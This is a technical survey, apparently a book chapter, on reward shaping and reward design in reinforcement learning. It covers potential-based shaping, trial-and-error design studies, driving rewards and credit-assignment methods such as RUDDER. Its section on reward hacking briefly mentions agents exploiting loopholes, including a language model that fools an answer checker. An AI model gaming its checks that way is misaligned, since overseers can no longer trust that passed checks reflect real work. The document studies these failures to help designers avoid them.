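How much this helps depends on the algorithm. With one-step updates and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for taking the key passes half its correct value after seven episodes with the key instead of about 200, ignoring noise from the coin flips. With whole-episode returns, the 1 added at the key and the 1 subtracted at the door cancel, so the comparison still takes 160 episodes per choice. The plain bonus helped in this case only because it doubled the key's value, and that doubling also distorted the task.

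Suppose the agent can put the key down and pick it up again. With a plain bonus of 1 for each pickup and $\gamma = 0.97$, an agent that picks up the key on every second step forever earns $1/(1 - 0.97^2)$, or about 16.9. The door is worth only 0.54 from the start of the corridor, so the agent never leaves. With the potential, picking up the key earns 0.97 and putting it down a step later earns $-1$, which is discounted to $-0.97$, so the cycle earns nothing in total.

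Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this difference in two 9-by-9 grid worlds. In one, the agent has to find the only gap in a wall, and in the other, the only gap in a strip of lava that ends the episode on contact. Some agents received a potential-based reward computed from the straight-line distance to the goal. Others received the same signal as a bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents with the bonus learned its task, and they went in loops in almost every test episode. Agents with the potential-based reward reached the goal in 97% of final test episodes in the wall task and 61% in the lava task.

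### Why a perfect potential would make the task easy

The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, the return to expect from each state under the best policy. With $\Phi = V^*$, the expected shaped reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

The best action in each state earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent can choose the action with the highest immediate reward, however late the real reward arrives. But anyone who knows $V^*$ has already solved the problem the agent was supposed to solve. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) call the proposal circular for this reason in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*.

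Designers can still use a rough estimate of each state's value. Klassen describes the grid world in which Ng and colleagues tested the idea. Each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. The agent therefore advances about 0.8 squares per move, so the estimated value of a state is minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can shorten learning substantially. More recently, researchers have obtained potentials from vision-language models, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

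### Shaping as a better first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed where the benefit of shaping comes from with a proof that compares two Q-learning agents. Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state. The first agent starts from estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$.

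Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the total change in an estimate since the start of training. It begins at zero for both agents. Suppose that it has been the same for both up to some step, and that both now have the same experience. The first agent's prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta(s,a)$$

and the second agent's is

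$$\delta' = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a)$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, it can move outside the maximum, where multiplying by the discount factor gives $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The two errors are then equal, so both agents make the same change to their estimates, and by induction they always will. They also behave alike, because their estimates differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, and the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimated values.

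Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent a first guess at the values. In the corridor, the designer could leave the rewards unchanged and set the initial value of every position with the key to 1. The door would then produce an error of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, because the agent already expected its reward. Wiewiora recommends this approach when the agent stores its values in a table. A designer cannot easily set a neural network's initial outputs state by state, so for a network the shaping reward is a convenient way to supply the guess.

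The same reasoning applies to the prediction errors used in generalised advantage estimation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that once the learned value function equals the unshaped one minus $\Phi$, the errors and the advantage estimates are identical to those without shaping. Shaping makes a difference only until the value function has adjusted to the potential.

Initial values also affect exploration, so a badly chosen potential can make exploration worse. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial values are too low, finding the goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than expected.

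### How much a good guess can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculated how much exploration a good estimate of the optimal values can save. They assume a finite number of states, episodes of a fixed length $H$, and known rewards between 0 and 1. The designer supplies this estimate, $\tilde V$, and a factor $\beta \ge 1$ such that $V^*(s) \le \beta\tilde V(s)$ in every state.

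Gupta and colleagues modify UCBVI, a standard method that adds a bonus to rarely tried actions so that the agent will test them. They make the bonuses proportional to $\tilde V$ instead of the largest possible return, and they cap every value estimate at $\beta\tilde V$. The agent soon abandons an action if even the capped values of the states it leads to are too low for the action to match the best one. It also stops visiting any state reachable only through such actions.

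They measure performance by regret, the total return lost over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of their bound is

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest value in the estimate, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states that the guess fails to rule out. The comparable bound without a guess has all the states under the square root and $H^2$ in front. A second term grows only logarithmically with $T$. For a given average loss per episode, the main term makes the number of episodes proportional to the number of remaining states, so ruling out half of them halves the bill.

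The experiments used small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal. When the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, the guess kept it out of the other half and saved a lot of exploration. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very inaccurate guesses hurt most in the corridors, where few routes led to the goal.

This is evidence that a good guess helps, but it is less direct evidence for shaping as engineers practise it, because the algorithm uses $\tilde V$ in its bonuses and caps rather than in an added reward of the form $F$. The researchers also made each guess by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so even their poor guesses contained information that a designer would not have.

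### What the theorem leaves open

The first condition that designers can get wrong is that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. If the potential in the corridor stayed at 1 after the agent reached the door with the key, the agent would never repay the 1 it received for taking the key. The shaping would then be a plain bonus, and an agent facing penalties of 1.5 would again take the key. It is less settled whether the potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) requires this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential, because running out of time is not an outcome of the task, and calculate that with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 324 steps the leftover is at most 4% of the largest potential.

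Setting the final potential to zero can make an agent fail more often during training. In the lava task, the potentials ran from -1 at the start towards 0 at the goal. If an agent stepped into the lava halfway to the goal, its potential rose from about -0.5 to 0, so it received a shaping reward of about 0.5. The best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, ending in the lava and reaching the goal give the same total shaping reward, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Those failures would matter when training a real robot, even if the final policy was perfect.

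The theorem also doesn't guarantee how fast an agent will learn. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for example by steering exploration away from useful states. In the lava task, agents with a potential based on the shortest safe path reached the goal in 93% of final test episodes, compared with 76% for unshaped agents and 61% for agents with the straight-line potential, which ignores the gap the agent has to find. Yet when the researchers narrowed the agent's field of view in the easier wall task, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 unshaped runs did. One possible explanation was that the potential gives a small reward at every step, even to an agent standing still, but reversing that reward did not solve the problem.

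Whether a potential helps also depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko consider a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at $Q_{\text{init}}$. The first update to an estimate raises it only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, so a useful potential has to put the shaped reward above this threshold for good steps and below it for bad ones. In their experiments on a 25 by 25 grid, an initial estimate of 0.01 worked well, but agents that started at -1 or 1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, even with the perfect potential $V^*$. At 1, each action's estimate falls when the agent first tries it, so the agent has to try them all. At -1, the first action the agent tries may end up with a higher estimate than all the untried ones, even if it is a bad action.

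Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

where $r$ is the task's ordinary reward per step. The shift adds $b$ to the reward for every step except one that ends the episode. In grid worlds where only the goal gave a reward, agents reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when $b$ matched the formula. The results were less reliable when every step cost 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and initial estimates of zero, the formula gives $b = 1$ and lowers the potential by 20, so ending an episode earns about 20 extra, even when the clock has simply run out. Some runs kept returning to a place where time had once run out and never learned to reach the goal.

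The shift also affected whether training worked for agents with neural networks, even though it does not change the ranking of policies. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of $-1$, only $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ led to reliable solutions, and $b = 1$ gave the best ones. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of $1$ while the pole stays up, agents with a zero or negative $b$ learned faster than unshaped agents, and those with a positive $b$ scored close to zero.

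### Potentials that change, and safe rewards without one

The potential can change over time. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the terms still cancel if the agent receives $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$, where $\Phi_k$ is the potential when the agent leaves $s$ and $\Phi_{k+1}$ is the potential when it reaches $s'$. The terms no longer cancel if a program stores old experience and later updates only the $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s')$ term.

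Adamczyk and colleagues avoid the circularity of $V^*$ by using the agent's current estimate of it. Their potential is $\eta V^{(n)}(s)$, where $V^{(n)}$ is the value estimate at training step $n$ and $\eta$ is a scale. They prove that learning converges when

$$-1 < \eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

In tests on 40 Atari games, the method raised the median score from about 45% to 60% of the human level. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. These counts are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of six scales for each game based on five runs per scale. The theory does not cover the results, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the proven limit on the scale is about 0.005, and the best overall scale was about 2, some 400 times larger.

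The source of the gain is also unclear, because this potential contains no outside knowledge. Adamczyk and colleagues show that no fixed potential produces the same updates, so Wiewiora's explanation does not apply. They prove that, for the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$ and dividing the rewards by the same number. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger learning steps.

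Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, drop the potential altogether. Their method starts with any added reward $F$ and corrects it only when it would reverse the verdict of the task reward. The agent learns separate value functions for the two rewards. Let $A_E$ be an action's advantage under the task reward alone, and let $A_I = F + \gamma V_I(s') - V_I(s)$ be its estimated advantage under the added reward. The correction is then

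$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min\big(0,\; -(A_E + A_I) - \varepsilon\big) & \text{if } A_E < 0 \\ \max\big(0,\; -(A_E + A_I)\big) & \text{if } A_E \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. If the task reward makes an action worse than average but the added reward makes it look good, the correction lowers the total to just below zero. If the added reward makes a good action look bad, the correction brings the total back up to zero. In all other cases the agent keeps the added reward in full, so the shaping total may depend on what the agent does, which a potential never allows. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that does not settle on a policy when a change to one action would clearly improve it.

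Forbes and colleagues tested the method in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. An earlier potential-based method gives the agent such bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the end. Because of discounting, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Another earlier method fades the bonus to zero halfway through training, and its agents got worse as the bonus disappeared. The new method beat both, and a version that phased in the correction also beat the uncorrected bonus, with a p-value of 0.038 over 20 runs each.

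### Why most practical rewards lack this form

Gupta and colleagues observe that engineers rarely use potential-based shaping. One reason is that many added reward terms are meant to change the best policy. Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalties, for example, would be pointless if they left the best policy unchanged.

Designers may also use rewards that aren't potential-based to give partial credit. Ace, the table tennis robot, earns a reward of 1 for touching the ball even if the shot then fails. A potential-based reward for the touch would have to be canceled when the episode ended. A failed shot and a complete miss would then have the same shaping total, but Ace's engineers wanted the policy to prefer the failed shot.

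Other terms add reward repeatedly and never subtract it later, such as the reward for each step on which a humanoid stays upright. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route an agent prefers. The designer of a walking robot wants it to stay up longer, but in a task with a finish line the same kind of term can work against finishing.

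Some practical terms come close to the required form. Sophy's bonus for gaining on an opponent and its equal penalty for falling back amount to $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, without the discount factor. This differs from potential-based shaping by a small reward at every step:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

With Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, the extra reward per step is about 1% of the potential. If an agent stayed in one state forever, its discounted total of extra reward would equal that state's potential. In a race, this rewards the car for staying ahead, as the designers would want. If the potential instead measured how close a robot was to a door, the robot would earn the extra reward for standing next to the door.

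## How hand-designed rewards go wrong

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. It then tested how well trial and error works, using a task small enough for a computer to find the best policy for any reward.

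### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

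A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task metric is itself such a reward, and a sparse one. The table compares it with the reward that one participant, P25, submitted:

| State | Task metric | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | -0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

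Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. The participants came from four US research universities, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning in some depth. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped their reward.

The locations of the food and water changed whenever a participant trained a new agent, so the reward had to work in every layout. For each submitted reward, the researchers computed the best policy and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the sparse reward did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 rewards (53%) did not encode the task in at least one layout.

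### Why P25's agent would drink forever

P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. Each judgement is sensible, because a thirsty agent cannot eat, but adding up the rewards causes a problem.

An agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step is hungry but not thirsty. It earns 0.3 a step, or 60 over an episode. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away. Suppose the agent sets out for it and is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way:

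| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating until thirsty | 10 on average | 9 × 1.0 - 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | -9 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

The agent would have earned 8.7 by drinking for those 29 steps. Only 39% of trips go this well ($0.9^9$), and on the rest the agent is thirsty before its first bite. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and never eat, which scores zero on the task metric. When the food is only three steps away, the agent gives up much less reward on the walk back and the two policies earn nearly the same reward, so a designer who tested only that layout could easily miss the fault.

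Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to participants choosing numbers by ranking how good each state was, whereas a learning algorithm adds the numbers up over time. In the transcripts, 83% of participants ranked states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of that 30%, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. It failed in the hardest layout.

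The format probably made the mistake easier. Participants attached four numbers to states, so the agent collected a state's reward again at every step it stayed there. A potential function would reward the agent for quenching its thirst and take the reward back when the thirst returned, but the format didn't let participants write one.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward, so that it works well with the algorithm and settings the designer happened to use and badly with others. To measure this, Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions for the gridworld and trained ten Q-learning agents with each one under each setting. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training, then compared the rankings:

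| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a value of 0.07 means that a pair of rewards ranks in the same order in both settings only 53.5% of the time.

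Some disagreement between discount factors is expected, because agents with different factors are solving quite different problems. With a factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of its value. This doesn't explain the disagreement between learning rates, since changing the learning rate leaves the problem unchanged. Random variation between runs also lowers the correlations, but the most extreme differences held up when the researchers repeated those comparisons 1,000 times.

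The choice of algorithm mattered too. With the reward [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent about 139,000 steps fed over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained with A2C spent about 15,000. If a team tunes a reward using its own new algorithm and then runs an older one on the same reward, the new algorithm's advantage may therefore come from the tuning.

Participants in the user study seem to have overfitted as well. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that beat their final one by more than 20,000 fed steps (2% of all training steps) with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because the margin is small and participants with several earlier rewards had many chances to exceed it. But some gaps were much larger. P20 replaced a reward that kept DDQN agents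 fed for 138,092 steps with one that kept them fed for 1,031.

The study covers one gridworld with a known task metric, and most of its participants were students with limited time. Engineers with weeks to work might catch more errors, but they usually face harder tasks with no agreed metric. Booth and colleagues recommend using one fixed reward to define the problem and a second that designers may tune to speed up learning.

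### Eight checks on driving rewards

Published work rarely makes that separation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, usually with help from their authors. It applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

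| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a manner of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably |
| 2. Preference order | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving that earns more than parking despite frequent crashes | All 9 tolerated more crashes than drunk 16- and 17-year-olds have |
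| 4. Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until training works | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step or end conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

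Of the eight closely studied papers that clearly used shaping, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites nine driving papers whose rewards leave out passenger comfort.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, illustrates the second check. The car earns 1 for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. It loses 0.00002 if it is completely wrecked, 2 if it moves fully onto the pavement and 2 if it moves fully into the opposite lane, with smaller penalties for partial damage or overlap. Knox and colleagues imagine a car on a one-kilometre route that reaches 60 kilometres per hour, veers fully into the other lane halfway along and is wrecked:

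- Crashing halfway earns 500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2, or about 501.
- Staying parked earns 0.
- Completing the trip earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

This reward ranks a drive that ends in a certain crash above leaving the car parked, though anyone would prefer the reverse. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Discounting doesn't change the ranking, because with a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the drive is still worth about 160 at the start. The reward does discourage crashing, since a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, but it never favours staying parked, however badly the car drives.

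Two rewards passed this check and failed the next. One of them, for crossing intersections, gave -0.01 per step, -10 for a crash and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of -10.1 for a crash, -1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Driving and waiting are equally good when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one crossing in six ends in a crash. To lower that to one in 10,000, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

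An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a penalty that large may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the true reward but starting training with a small one and raising it as the agent improves.

Researchers still use low crash penalties in simulation. The simpler of two baseline rewards in the driving benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 2 for reaching the goal and -0.5 for a collision. If a trip earns each amount at most once, driving earns more on average than staying parked whenever more than one trip in five succeeds.

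### Two sources of reward hacking

An agent that earns reward in unintended ways is said to be reward hacking, or specification gaming. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Knox and colleagues object that the usual terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

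One proposed test for a suspected reward loophole is to take a recorded run with the bad behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If it has the lower return, it is more likely that training failed to find a better policy that the reward already favours.

A loophole can come from a **wrong statement of the task**, where the reward omits an outcome or gives it the wrong weight. CARLA's damage term is an example, and a language model that fools an answer checker exploits a similar gap. Even a measure of progress that seems harmless can misstate the task. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that drops every passenger off halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather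 use the second.

A loophole can also come from a **learning aid that changes the task**. P25's reward of 0.3 for not being thirsty was meant to lead the agent towards eating, just as the bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal was meant to get it there. One racing reward in the driving survey penalised distance from the centre of the track, and its designers reported that the car stayed in the centre instead of taking the best line. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car would also receive for staying parked.

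These failures need different repairs. Better training cannot fix a reward that misstates the task, and may make the results worse, because a stronger optimiser finds more of the loopholes. The designer has to learn more about what people want. A reward term added to help the agent learn can be useful, and for an agent with limited abilities the best reward may even differ from the task metric. If the added term causes problems, the designer can convert it into a potential function, fade it out or remove it.

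Simple rewards have become more practical in driving. Early ones worked only on roads without other traffic, so designers added terms for speed, position and comfort. The agent in *CaRL* (2025) earns reward only for completing its route, and loses part of that reward while breaking rules such as the speed limit. Raising the batch size, the number of samples in each training update, from 256 to 1,024 greatly improved this agent. It overtook one trained with a complex reward, which did not benefit in the same way. Some of the extra terms may therefore have been compensating for small batches.

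### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who has only seen dirt and grass will not think to penalise lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from this example and propose **inverse reward design**, in which the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment, but not that it works well elsewhere.

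In their model, a reward is a set of weights $w$ on features of a route, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w^*$ the intended ones and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the robot's routes when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

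where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$.

If the training map has no lava, the lava feature is zero on every route, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula and the written reward provides no information about it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to weights of -10, 0 and 10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would have no reason to avoid lava. The researchers' robot instead plans for the worst plausible reward, here the one with a weight of -10, and goes around the lava.

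The researchers trained the robot on grid maps without lava, then tested it on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The problem became harder when the robot had no lava feature and the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. In all these tests, the researchers chose the written rewards themselves or generated them at random.

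Booth and colleagues' study provides some evidence from real designers, many of whose rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. It also exposes a weakness in the model, which treats designers' errors as independent noise, but ranking states instead of adding up rewards is a systematic error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava.

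### Helping designers write better rewards

The same inference can make the designer's job easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each training environment. The program multiplies the probabilities from all of these rewards to infer one common reward, so a designer can fix the behaviour in one environment without breaking it in another.

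They tested this with 30 people on a grid navigation task and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than designing one reward for all of them. The resulting rewards also led to 70% less regret (the true reward lost by the robot's plans) in new environments.

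The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. The time saving was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were online workers who saw the desired route and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas a real designer must also decide what the robot should do.

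He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, look for environments where the current reward is likely to fail. Their program keeps a set of rewards the designer might plausibly have intended and proposes the environment where the designer's next revision should narrow that set the most. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward.

Fourteen robotics experts used the method to design rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. After four rounds, their rewards caused fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards designed with random environments or with the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes often repeated problems that the experts had already solved, while a road with only two other cars could reveal a crash. The program can only propose situations that its simulator can produce, so it would miss a problem involving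 lava if the simulator didn't include lava.

A reward can also be scored before any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a domain expert to compare pairs of runs and then check whether the reward ranks them the same way. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. This extends Knox and colleagues' second check to many pairs. Potential-based shaping does not change the score if all runs start from the same distribution of states. In a test with 11 practitioners on Hungry Thirsty, they selected rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score.

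Choosing a ready-made reward is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six of them saw the score while tuning, and agents trained with their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Tuning was laborious either way, with an average of 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without it.

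## Tracing a delayed outcome back to the actions that caused it

To reward intermediate progress, a designer has to know which steps deserve credit. Several methods instead keep the sparse reward and learn from finished episodes which actions led to it.

### Rewarding changes in a prediction

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a recurrent network to predict the final return of an episode. The network reads the states and actions in order, stores information from earlier steps and updates its prediction after every step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step.

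Consider the corridor without its coin flips, and an agent that takes the key half the time. Before the choice, the best prediction of the return is 0.5. It rises to 1 if the agent takes the key and falls to 0 otherwise:

| Moment | Prediction with key | New reward | Prediction without key | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choice | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Each of the 20 steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
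| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

The rewards for the choice equal the two advantages, and they arrive immediately. The 0.5 at the start is the same in every episode, so it does not affect what the agent learns. With the earlier penalties of 1.5 for carrying the key, taking the key would earn -0.25, so the agent would still learn to leave it.

The total return stays the same even when the predictions are wrong, because RUDDER adds the remaining error as a correction at the end. Let $\hat g_0$ be the prediction before the first action, $\hat g_t$ the prediction after action $t$, and $G$ the actual return. Then

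$$\hat g_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}\big) + \big(G - \hat g_T\big) = G$$

The predictions cancel just as potentials do, so a badly trained network leaves the best policy unchanged, although its errors can slow learning.

Suppose a designer uses the prediction as the potential in potential-based shaping, with no discounting and a final potential of zero. The last step then earns $G - \hat g_{T-1}$, which equals the sum of RUDDER's last step and correction, and every earlier step earns the change in the prediction. The two schemes differ only by the constant $\hat g_0$. RUDDER in effect learns a potential from data, and this potential can depend on the whole episode so far instead of only the current state. *RREDCoT* (2026) and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) adapt this idea to language models.

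With a perfect network, the expected reward for a step is $Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, and the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The agent can then compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards, however late the original reward arrives.

The state at the door shows whether the agent has the key, so the network can predict the return from the last state without detecting when the agent took the key. Its prediction could stay at 0.5 until the end, which would put all the credit back at the door. RUDDER therefore gives the network the differences between consecutive states. The key appears in these differences only at the step where the agent takes it, so the network has to store that event. The training also penalises wrong predictions at every step, which helps the network learn to detect important events early.

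### How well RUDDER worked

One of the test tasks was a small grid world in which only the first two moves matter. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of the episode, while any other first two moves give 50 immediately. With a delay of 20 steps, two versions of RUDDER needed about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes on average to reach 90% of the best return. Agents with potential-based shaping needed between 170,000 and 190,000, even though the potentials came from RUDDER's redistribution. The best related method, whose potential depends on actions as well as states, needed about 36,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute the gap to the original reward, which shaping leaves at the end of the episode. A potential cancels that reward only if it matches the return exactly at the last step.

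The gains were much less consistent on 52 Atari games. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Adding RUDDER gave a higher final score in 29 games and a lower one in most of the others, which is close to an even split. The table shows final scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
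| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
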